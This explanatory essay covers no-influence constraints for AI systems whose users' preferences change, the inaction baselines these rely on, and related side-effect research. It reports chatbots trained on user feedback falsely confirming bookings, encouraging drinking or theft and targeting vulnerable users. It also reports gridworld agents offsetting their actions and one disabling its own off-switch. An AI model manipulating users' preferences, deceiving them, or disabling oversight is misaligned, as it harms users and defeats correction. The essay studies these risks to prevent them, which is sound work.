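# Constraints that forbid an AI system from changing people's preferences, and the no-intervention baseline they rely on

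## Why a system that serves people can gain by changing what they want

A no-influence constraint lets an AI system whose task is to satisfy people raise a person's satisfaction only in ways that leave their future preferences as they would have been if the system had done nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes the constraint in a comparison of eight possible aims for a system whose users change their minds over time, partly because of the system.

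Most training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed, and train the system to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may well achieve that more easily than months of encouragement would. Alice would end up content, but with a result that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

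Nobody in this story set out to build a manipulative assistant. The incentive comes from what the assistant adds up.

### A model in which preferences move

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect larger rewards. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. The horizon, H, is the number of time steps over which the system adds up its reward, so with a horizon of 1 only the next reward counts.

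The usual mathematical setting for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function that scores every step. Using the same reward function throughout assumes that people's preferences don't change.

Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a preference state, θ, as well as a world state, s. The preference state stands for whatever in the person determines how they evaluate outcomes at that moment. Given the current s and θ and the system's action a, the transition rule gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next preference state, so the system's actions can change the person's preference state as well as the world. Each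 preference state has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), which is the value that a person in θ puts on the system taking action a in state s and the world ending up in s′.

They call θ the cognitive state, a broader term than preferences, because methods that learn a reward function from human feedback also pick up beliefs, moods and errors of judgement. For example, a method that learns from clicks will infer that people prefer clickbait.

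One can fold θ into the description of the world and get an ordinary decision process with one reward function, but only after deciding which θ to use to evaluate each step. Keeping θ separate makes that decision explicit. The decision matters because people have opinions about what should happen to them in states of mind they are not currently in. Most would object today to a future in which a machine manipulates them and they enjoy it.

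### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An obvious way to decide is to let people judge each moment as they are at that moment. Adding up those judgements gives the real-time reward:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

The system then looks for the policy with the highest expected U. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already do roughly this, since their reward at each step is a click or another sign of engagement, which depends on the user's frame of mind at that point.

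Their main example has one person, Bob, one state of the world and two preference states, natural and influenced. In the natural state, Bob wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him some, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which puts him in the natural state for the next step, whichever state he was in before. Bob's preferences when the system acts determine the reward for that step.

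| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts out natural. With a horizon of 2, doing nothing twice earns 10 + 10 = 20. Influencing twice earns −100 from natural Bob and then +100 from influenced Bob, which makes 0, so the system does best to leave him alone. With one more step, doing nothing earns 30 and influencing earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In general the totals are 10H for doing nothing and 100H − 200 for influencing, no mixture of the two beats the better of them, and influencing wins at every horizon from 3 upward. At a horizon of 10 it wins by 800 to 100. (A table in the paper's appendix lists Bob's influence as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both these sums and the paper's main text.)

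Influenced Bob really is satisfied, and the total really is higher. A defender of real-time reward can therefore say that if the numbers are right, the system ought to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and that people who recoil from this don't believe the numbers. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that a unit of natural Bob's satisfaction is comparable with a unit of influenced Bob's. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting natural Bob object more strongly, with a penalty that grows with the horizon, doesn't help either, because influenced Bob could raise his own figures in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever.

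Another of their toy cases is harder to explain away. Before any influence, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After influence, the same person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by the same margin, but the influenced person rates everything higher. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore influence the person at every step except the last, even though neither version wants it to. Over three steps, never influencing earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

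The numbers in Bob's table are not enough to establish manipulation, though. Carroll and colleagues attach the same numbers to a different story, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to go and exercise. Diana dislikes the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energised. Plenty of people would side with the energised Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to influenced Bob's.

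### When influence starts to pay

In Bob's case, changing him maximises real-time reward once the horizon reaches 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when this must happen in a simple class of cases, which have two preference states, finitely many states of the world, deterministic transitions, and one particular action that irreversibly changes the person. Suppose that some policy earns more real-time reward per step in the long run after the change than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

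In the proof, changing the person's preferences takes a limited number of steps. The system may do very badly during those steps, but that loss happens only once. Afterwards the system gains a fixed amount per step on average, and however small that amount is, over a long enough run the total exceeds the loss. For Bob, the first influencing step scores 110 less than doing nothing and each later step scores 90 more, so two later steps are enough. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing brings natural Bob back. The system has to keep influencing him to keep the gain, but it always can, so the same calculation applies.

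A system can gain by changing what a person wants if it can give them preferences that are, on average, easier to satisfy than their current ones. This is a weak condition, since the change can be small and the person need not be gullible.

A short horizon works in Bob's case, but not for clickbait. Clickbait wins a click now and loses trust later, so a system with a horizon of 1 serves it, while a system that looks further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, makes the related argument that ratings of chatbots given by users or annotators within a single session favour validation and smoothness over how the person fares later.

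In some cases, influencing people is the better choice only at intermediate horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while inaction yields 1 every time. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15. It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is in practice. A recommender that always picks the video with the best predicted effect on total session time seems to have a short horizon because it plans only one pick ahead, but its prediction covers the whole session. If the developer keeps retraining the predictor on fresh results, and it is accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that a long-horizon system would have found.

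### Scoring everything by the initial preferences

One possible fix is to score every step by θ₀, the person's preference state at the start, rather than by their changed preferences. The system then gains nothing by making the person easier to please, because the changed person's ratings don't count toward the total. Something similar happens when a developer first learns a model of what a person wants and then trains a system against that frozen model. For natural Bob, the best policy under this scoring is always to do nothing, which is the answer most people would hope for.

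It gives that answer because Bob happened to start out natural. If he starts out influenced, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If an accident turns him back into natural Bob, who doesn't want this, the best policy is to influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where the system keeps a person in a preference state they would otherwise have left. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at that point endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them later. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more encouragement.

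This can also fail in ways other than lock-in. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. If outcomes are scored by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences. So an objective that doesn't account for changes in preference can still cause one, and here it moves the man away from the preferences it was meant to serve.

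Today's assistants tend to rely on outdated preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on long simulated histories in which a life event had changed what the user wanted. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain. These are failures to detect change rather than attempts to prevent it, but any method that scores behaviour by current preferences will need a way to identify them.

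The no-influence constraint leaves the scoring to the person of the moment and restricts the policies instead.

### What training has produced so far

The argument so far concerns optimal policies, which real training may never find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the policies that training does find. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative examples. The conversations started from about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like talks, bookings,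 advice on risky choices, and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through. It encouraged users who wanted approval for drinking or theft. When users were undecided about something risky, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to identify those users and behaved well with nearly everyone else. In a follow-up, all users opened their conversations identically, so the chatbot could tell which were gameable only from the rest of the conversation. Even then, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

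Countermeasures did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up to three quarters of the training examples. Filtering out bad conversations with another model stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking.

These results only partly support the argument about Bob. The models date from 2024 and were small (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and the experiments involved no real people. The conversations behind the results lasted one or two turns. Attempts at up to ten turns were too unstable to show more harm, so the prediction about long horizons remains untested here. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" because they think the chatbot mostly exploited flaws in how users give ratings and did not change what users value in any lasting way. The experiments do show that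 ordinary training can lead a chatbot to gain reward by exploiting users' weaknesses, even when very few users have them.

Real deployments contain the same loop. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback. The paper names sycophancy, telling users what they would like to hear, as one risk of learning from that feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI. A later paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shift, but not how feedback changes the model, which Williams and colleagues measured. A direct test of the worry about Bob would need to measure both effects and follow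 people long enough to see whether their preferences stayed changed.

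## The constraint and how it blocks manipulation

People's preferences also change on their own, so a claim that a system changed what someone wants needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They assume that one of the system's actions amounts to doing nothing, and define the inaction policy, π₀, as taking that action at every step. Their definitions assume this action is known, though in practice it can be hard to identify.

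A preference path, ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …), lists the person's preference state at each of the H steps at which the system acts. A policy and the transition rule together give every possible path a probability. P(ξ | π) is the probability of the path ξ when the system follows the policy π. Three definitions follow:

- The natural evolution is P(ξ | π₀), the distribution over preference paths under the inaction policy.
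- A policy π exerts influence if P(ξ | π) differs from P(ξ | π₀) for at least one path.
- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it exerts influence.

Because influence is a difference between probabilities, one person's change of mind doesn't establish it. If a woman becomes a vegetarian while using a cooking assistant, but was just as likely to do so without it, the assistant had no influence on her in this sense. It also doesn't matter whether anyone intended the change or whether it did her good. An objective creates an influence incentive only if every optimal policy changes the natural evolution of people's preferences. Without such an incentive, training might still settle on an optimal policy that exerts influence.

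The constrained real-time objective is then:

maximise E[U | π] over the policies π for which P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π₀) for every path ξ

U is the real-time reward from Bob's example, and E[U | π] is its average over everything that can happen when the system follows π.

Before reaching this objective, Carroll and colleagues consider a softer one that scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment without the system. This avoids locking people into their initial preferences, but it doesn't stop the system from changing them. The man who dreams of being a poet would keep his ambition if nobody interfered, so this scoring still rewards pushing him into a life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a constraint that forbids influence and return to real-time reward, which they consider plausible once influence is no longer a concern.

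At each step, some fraction of people (or some probability, for a single person) is in each preference state, and the people in that state give the system's behaviour a certain average rating. The expected total real-time reward is the sum of these ratings, each weighted by its fraction. A system without the constraint can raise the total by serving people better in the states they are in, or by moving them into states in which they give higher ratings. Showing Bob conspiracy theories raises the total in the second way. The constraint prevents the system from changing the fractions, so it can raise the total only by serving people better.

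The constraint doesn't answer every objection to real-time reward. If a person naturally grows more enthusiastic with age, the older self's ratings count for more, and the system may give the younger self less so that it can save resources for the older one, all without influencing anybody. The constraint removes the incentive to create enthusiastic selves, but the system still adds up the ratings of the selves that develop naturally, which requires those ratings to be comparable.

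### Removing policies, then ranking the rest

The constraint first removes every policy that changes the distribution over preference paths, however much reward it would earn. The objective then ranks the remaining policies by reward.

With a horizon of 3, the system has eight possible sequences of actions toward Bob, who starts out natural (N) and may become influenced (I).

| Actions | Bob's preference path | Meets the constraint | Real-time reward |
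|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | N, N, N | yes | 30 |
| nothing, nothing, show | N, N, N | yes | −80 |
| nothing, show, nothing | N, N, I | no | −190 |
| nothing, show, show | N, N, I | no | 10 |
| show, nothing, nothing | N, I, N | no | −190 |
| show, nothing, show | N, I, N | no | −300 |
| show, show, nothing | N, I, I | no | −100 |
| show, show, show | N, I, I | no | 100 |

If the system does nothing, Bob is certain to stay natural at every step. Six of the eight action sequences produce a different path, so the constraint forbids them, including the one that earns 100. Of the two still allowed, the system chooses to do nothing three times, which earns 30. The other shows Bob a conspiracy theory only at the last step, and is allowed because it affects him after the path has ended. In this example, the system rejects it because it earns less. Randomising doesn't get around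 the constraint, since even a 1% chance of showing Bob a conspiracy theory at the first or second step gives some probability to a path that has none under inaction.

The first step does not depend on the size of the rewards. It would remove the same six sequences even if influenced Bob valued conspiracy theories at a million instead of 100. Rewards can outweigh a penalty, however. If a developer subtracted 1,000 points once from any policy that changes Bob, constant influence would earn 100H − 1,200, compared with 10H for inaction, and would again be the better choice at horizons of 14 or more.

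Bob's case makes the constraint look like an order to do nothing, because the system can only influence him or leave him alone. A made-up example shows how a constrained system can still act usefully. An assistant has three actions. "Help" is worth 5 and leaves the user's preferences unchanged. "Persuade" is worth 1 and permanently changes her preferences so that any later help is worth 20 to her. Doing nothing is worth 0. Without the constraint, the best plan over three steps is to persuade once and then help twice, for a total of 1 + 20 + 20 = 41. Helping once before persuading lowers the total to 5 + 1 + 20 = 26.

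The user's preferences would never change if the assistant did nothing, so the constraint rules out every plan that persuades her at the first or second step. It allows any mixture of helping and doing nothing. The best remaining plan is to help three times, which earns 15 points, 26 fewer than the unconstrained optimum but 15 more than doing nothing. Helping is allowed because it improves the user's situation without changing her preferences, though few real actions separate the two so cleanly.

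Whether the 26 points are a real loss depends on what "persuade" stands for. Most people would be glad to lose them if it means making the user dependent on the assistant, but if it means teaching her a skill that lets her get more out of each answer, the constraint has blocked something she might thank the assistant for. The constraint depends only on the probabilities, which are the same in both cases. For the same reason, it forbids both the personal trainer's nudge to Diana and Bob's conspiracy theories.

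Inaction always meets the constraint, since its distribution over paths equals itself. At least one policy is therefore always permitted, and the best permitted policy has an expected real-time reward at least as high as that of inaction.

At the other extreme, the constraint rules out no policies. Carroll and colleagues call a person's preferences uninfluenceable if all policies lead to their natural evolution. The system can then maximise real-time reward as if the constraint didn't exist. Uninfluenceable preferences may still change, as long as the system doesn't affect how. For example, someone's appetite for soup may rise every winter whatever a recipe app does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this framework, maintains that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. If influence is unavoidable, hardly any system that talks to people deals with uninfluenceable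 preferences, and an exact constraint may leave such a system few options besides doing nothing.

### Why the constraint covers whole paths

A simpler rule would require the fraction of people in each preference state at each step to equal the fraction under inaction. This rule uses only the marginal distribution at each step, while the constraint uses the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each complete path through the preference states.

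Suppose everybody starts out undecided about music. If a music service does nothing, half of them settle on jazz after the first step, the other half settle on opera, and nobody changes again. Now suppose the service instead converts every jazz lover to opera and every opera lover to jazz halfway through. This reverses everyone's taste, but half the people still prefer jazz and half prefer opera at every step after the first, so all the marginals are exactly what they would have been if the service had done nothing.

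The joint distribution shows the difference. With a horizon of 5, inaction produces two paths, each with probability ½: (undecided, jazz, jazz, jazz, jazz) and (undecided, opera, opera, opera, opera). The swap gives both paths probability 0 and instead produces (undecided, jazz, jazz, opera, opera) and (undecided, opera, opera, jazz, jazz).

The service could easily have a reason to swap the two groups' tastes. If jazz lovers are running out of jazz recordings they haven't heard, and opera lovers are running out of operas, the swap gives both groups new music to hear and raises everyone's satisfaction. Requiring equal marginals prevents the system from making the population as a whole easier to please, but it doesn't protect any particular person from a change that is offset by an opposite change in someone else. Comparing whole paths protects people in this case because it also fixes how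 likely a person who loves jazz today is to love it tomorrow.

### A restriction on policies

Carroll and colleagues base their general framework on scores for trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of the world states, preference states and actions in one run. They prove in their Theorem 2 that, for any such score, an ordinary decision process exists with the same optimal policies. To construct it, they add the whole history to the current state, give no reward until the last step, and then give the score of the entire trajectory as the reward.

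The theorem doesn't directly cover the constrained objective, because the constraint applies to a policy's whole distribution over paths, and a single trajectory may not show that the policy has broken it. Suppose a listener, if left alone, will settle on jazz or opera with equal probability. In its one decision that matters, the system can wait, for a reward of 0, or recommend either genre, which earns a reward of 1 and makes the listener settle on that genre. A system that always recommends jazz influences the listener, because it raises the probability of jazz from ½ to 1. But each run produces a preference path that inaction also produces half the time, so a single run doesn't reveal the influence.

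Now consider a system that tosses a fair coin to decide which kind of music to recommend. The listener ends up with jazz half the time and opera half the time, exactly as under inaction, so this policy meets the constraint. It earns 1, while the only permitted policy that doesn't randomise is to wait, which earns 0. (Whether steering people by coin toss really leaves them alone is another matter.)

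No score for trajectories can reproduce this result. The coin-tosser's expected score is the average of the scores for always recommending jazz and always recommending opera. If the coin-tosser is optimal, neither policy can score above that average, so both must equal it and be optimal too. A developer who replaced the constraint with a reward would therefore have to accept both policies, which the constraint forbids.

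Limits of this kind are familiar in reinforcement learning. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a system's objective, starting from the known result that rewards for single steps cannot express some tasks.

### Finding the best permitted policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard framework for reinforcement learning with constraints as a decision process that has costs as well as a reward, with a limit on the expected total of each cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit.

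The no-influence constraint fits this framework once the state includes the person's preference path so far, because two people who both love opera now may have arrived there by different paths. The developer then defines one cost for each complete path, which is 1 if the person followed that path and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is the probability of the path, and the upper limit is its probability under inaction. These limits force each path to be exactly as likely as under inaction. Probabilities add up to 1 under both policies, so one path can only be less likely if another is more likely, which the limits forbid.

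Backward induction solves an ordinary decision process with a fixed horizon by finding the best action for every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. This works because the best action in one situation doesn't depend on what the system would do in a different one. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that the method no longer works when there are constraints, because the optimal policy may have to randomise. In the music example, the system may recommend jazz only as often as it recommends opera, so the right probability for one recommendation depends on the probability of the other.

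Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities, can solve this problem. The unknowns are the probabilities that, at a given step, the system is in a given state and takes a given action. They cannot be negative, and the probability of arriving in a state must equal the total probability of the actions taken there. The expected reward and the probability of each preference path are both weighted sums of the unknowns, so the no-influence constraint adds one linear equation per path. Dividing each unknown by the probability of being in that state at that step then gives the policy.

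For the music example, let j, o and w be the probabilities of recommending jazz, recommending opera and waiting. The program maximises j + o subject to j + o + w = 1 and j + w/2 = ½. The second equation keeps the probability of ending up with jazz at one half. Together the equations make j and o equal, and their sum is largest when j = o = ½, which is the coin toss.

The number of paths is a problem because it grows exponentially with the horizon, H. With two preference states and a known starting state, there are 2 to the power H − 1 paths, which is 4 for a horizon of 3, 512 for a horizon of 10, and more than 500 million for a horizon of 30. Someone who checks a recommender several times a day passes 30 steps within two weeks, and a realistic model of a person would need far more than two preference states.

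The optimal policy can also become unwieldy. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), a paper on scheduling sensors, cites a classical bound for constrained decision processes, under which the optimum can be a random mixture of deterministic policies, with at most one more policy than there are constraints. For long-run averages, the paper tightens this bound by counting only independent constraints that bind at the optimum. The music example is consistent with the tighter bound, since it has one independent constraint and mixes two deterministic policies. For a constraint with one equation per path, a bound of this kind allows enormous mixtures, although many problems will need much smaller ones.

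For problems too large to solve exactly, Achiam and colleagues developed a method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps and checks at each step that the estimated costs stay close to their limits. They used it to train simulated robots to move around within safety limits. Carroll and colleagues say they mostly set tractability aside, but they cite this work among the techniques that make most of their eight objectives easy to optimise.

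That seems optimistic for an exact no-influence constraint. Achiam and colleagues guarantee only that a policy nearly satisfies each limit after an update, with a bound on the overshoot. A small overshoot may be acceptable when there are a few limits on a robot's movements. But with 512 paths, an overshoot of 0.001 on each of 511 would let the system shift about half of the total probability away from the remaining one. The method could at least start safely from inaction, a policy that already meets every limit.

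### Influence as a side effect

The constraint also forbids influence that doesn't increase the system's reward. Other work on manipulation is often narrower. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study whether a system could gain or lose by affecting a particular variable, such as a user's opinions. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximises.

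Everitt and colleagues test for an instrumental control incentive by supposing that the system acts optimally but the user's opinions turn out as if it had made some other decision, while everything else follows from its actual decision. If this changes the expected utility, and does so for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

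In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks that the system is trying to maximise. This chain makes an incentive to change the user's opinions possible. They suggest breaking it by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the user would have clicked on originally. The developer could train this model to predict clicks on posts offered one at a time, so that its predictions don't include the effects of earlier posts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward.

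But the posts still affect the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects of this kind from their definition, even when every optimal policy has them. Carroll and colleagues count them, and give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The system gains nothing from changing the user, but if its random behaviour makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction, the objective creates an influence incentive by their definition. The redesigned recommender could fail in the same way if the posts with the most predicted clicks are also the ones that change people most.

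The argument for the narrower definition is that accidental effects tend to be milder than effects that benefit the system. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is reliably true. They cite a 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which formalised the idea as a property called stability. Results from that paper's simulated recommender suggest that many real settings lack this property.

A system can also have an instrumental control incentive without an influence incentive. With a horizon of 2, the system does best to leave Bob alone, so real-time reward creates no influence incentive. But if Bob had become influenced after the first step while the system still did nothing, its total reward would have been 10 − 100 = −90 instead of 20. The system still has an instrumental control incentive because its reward depends on Bob's preferences.

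The two approaches also require different knowledge. Everitt and colleagues can tell from the arrows in a diagram which incentives are possible, without knowing how strong any of the effects are. To verify the no-influence constraint, a developer needs to know the probability of every preference path under both the proposed policy and inaction.

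## What counts as doing nothing

The constraint compares a policy with inaction, so what it forbids depends on how inaction is defined. Researchers faced the same problem earlier, in work on side effects. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't penalize breaking it. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing the world. Such a penalty needs a baseline, which is a situation to compare with the actual one.

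### The candidate baselines

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early no-intervention baseline for very powerful systems. Their system maximises u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the system on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

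They then describe the world by a huge number of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. In one version, R is the largest difference between the probability of any combination of values with the system on and with it off. Requiring R to be zero would give a condition much like the no-influence constraint, but applied to measurements of the world instead of preference paths.

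Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it. They compare three baselines: the state in which the system started, the state that would have resulted if it had never acted, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing instead of its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the third, called the stepwise baseline, in *Conservative Agency*.

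All of these have counterparts for preferences, and a system that cannot do nothing needs a further option:

- **Frozen baseline.** The person stays in the initial preference state, θ₀, at every step with probability 1.
- **Inaction from the start.** This is the natural evolution, P(ξ | π₀), which Carroll and colleagues use.
- **Stepwise baseline.** When the world is in state s and the person in θ, an action a passes only if P(θₜ₊₁ | s, θ, a) = P(θₜ₊₁ | s, θ, nothing). A projected version compares the whole remaining path, from θₜ₊₁ to the end, and assumes that the system does nothing after step t in both cases.
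- **Reference policy.** Some ordinary behaviour, such as showing posts in order of date or picking them at random, takes the place of π₀.

Turner and colleagues point out that each of their baselines depends on an assumption about the world. The starting state makes sense as a baseline if things are already in good order. Inaction from the start makes sense if the processes already under way will put things in order, and the stepwise baseline makes sense if those processes keep adjusting to what the system does. For a person, the corresponding assumptions are that her present preferences are right, that they would develop well if the system left her alone, or that they will develop well from whatever state the system has brought her to.

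### Sushi, vases and an off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the two more refined penalties led the agent to knock the dish off, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone almost every time.

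In another test environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase toward its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a penalty based on inaction from the start keeps penalizing the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Penalties that ignored reversible changes mostly avoided this, since the agent can always put a vase back. The stepwise baseline avoided it under every version of the penalty because it penalizes removing the vase only once, when the agent earns the reward.

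Turner and colleagues used a penalty that measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over the other goals i

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. The method worked even with randomly generated goals. With the stepwise baseline, the agent behaved well in all five gridworlds. When only the baseline was changed, to inaction from the start, the agent failed in the vase world and passed the other four. With the starting state as the baseline, it disabled its own off-switch and interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

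The off-switch also revealed a weakness in the stepwise baseline. The agent had two time steps to disable the switch before it shut the agent down. A version of the method that looked only one step ahead disabled it, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly reduces what it could achieve. In a worked example, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With the value used in the experiments, 0.996, that is 250. Turner and colleagues corrected this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, since a comparison at one future moment misses whatever happens after it.

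These are toy worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues also had a perfect simulator of what inaction would have led to. The experiments show that the bad incentives exist, but not how often they would arise elsewhere. A later review, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), still called a formal definition of low impact elusive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the penalty of Turner and colleagues and adjusts its weight while the system is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method still measures impact from a baseline action that somebody has to choose first.

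### Holding a person's preferences still

A constraint with a frozen baseline permits only policies under which the person never changes. If she would change anyway and the system cannot prevent it, no policy satisfies the constraint, including inaction. A simple penalty for making the starting state harder to reach had a similar problem in the sushi world. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour.

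Under a frozen baseline, the system must prevent a change in preferences whenever it can. A reading app for a ten-year-old who loves stories about ponies would have to make sure that she still loved them at fifteen. Carroll and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a simulated kitchen, where a human player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to prefer whichever job they have just done. The player initially cares only about deliveries. A robot that scores everything by those initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from putting even one onion into a pot, although the onion would help the team, because the player might start to enjoy that job. The robot's reason in this example comes from the scoring, but a frozen baseline would require the same obstruction under any scoring, as long as the robot could carry it out.

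### Help that the system must cancel

Using inaction from the start as the baseline allows natural change, but it can give the system an incentive to offset the effects of its own actions. For example, suppose a cooking assistant with a horizon of 3 can find a woman a Vietnamese recipe for dinner at step 0. Her tastes are narrow and would stay narrow without the recipe. If she cooks the dish, she will become curious about other cuisines by step 2, unless the assistant discourages her at step 1 by telling her that such dishes are too difficult for her. Finding the recipe adds 10 to the reward, discouraging her subtracts 1, and nothing else affects it.

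| Plan | Her tastes at steps 0, 1, 2 | Reward | Inaction from the start | Stepwise, one step ahead | Stepwise, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | narrow, narrow, narrow | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Help | narrow, narrow, broad | 10 | fails | passes | fails |
| Help, then discourage | narrow, narrow, narrow | 9 | passes | fails | fails |

Without any constraint, the assistant would only give her the recipe, for a reward of 10. It would have no reason to discourage her, since her curiosity doesn't lower its reward. The no-influence constraint forbids giving her the recipe alone, but permits it if the assistant also manipulates her by discouraging her. This combination is the best permitted plan.

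In the vase example, the agent let the world depart from the baseline for a while and then restored it. The constraint forbids this for preferences because it covers whole paths. If the woman had become curious at step 1 and lost interest by step 2, the plan would have failed. Such a plan can pass only if the system prevents the change before it appears, which may be harder for the person to notice because she never had the interest.

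Some offsetting is welcome, however. A homework assistant might give a student the answer she needs tonight and then set her a practice problem so that she doesn't come to rely on the assistant. If the numbers are the same, this is mathematically identical to discouraging the cook, so a rule against all offsetting would forbid the practice problem too.

### Starting the comparison afresh at each step

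The stepwise baseline removes the reward for discouraging the cook. Once she has the recipe, her tastes would broaden if the system did nothing, so discouraging her at step 1 counts as influence. Whether the recipe also counts as influence depends on how far ahead the comparison extends.

Under a one-step comparison, the assistant is allowed to give her the recipe, because her tastes at step 1 are narrow whether or not it does. This is the most appealing result in the table, but the plan passes only because the comparison misses a delayed effect. An article that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist two steps later would pass for the same reason. By then, doing nothing would no longer prevent the change, so the baseline would include it. Since many preferences form slowly, a one-step comparison could miss most of the influence that matters.

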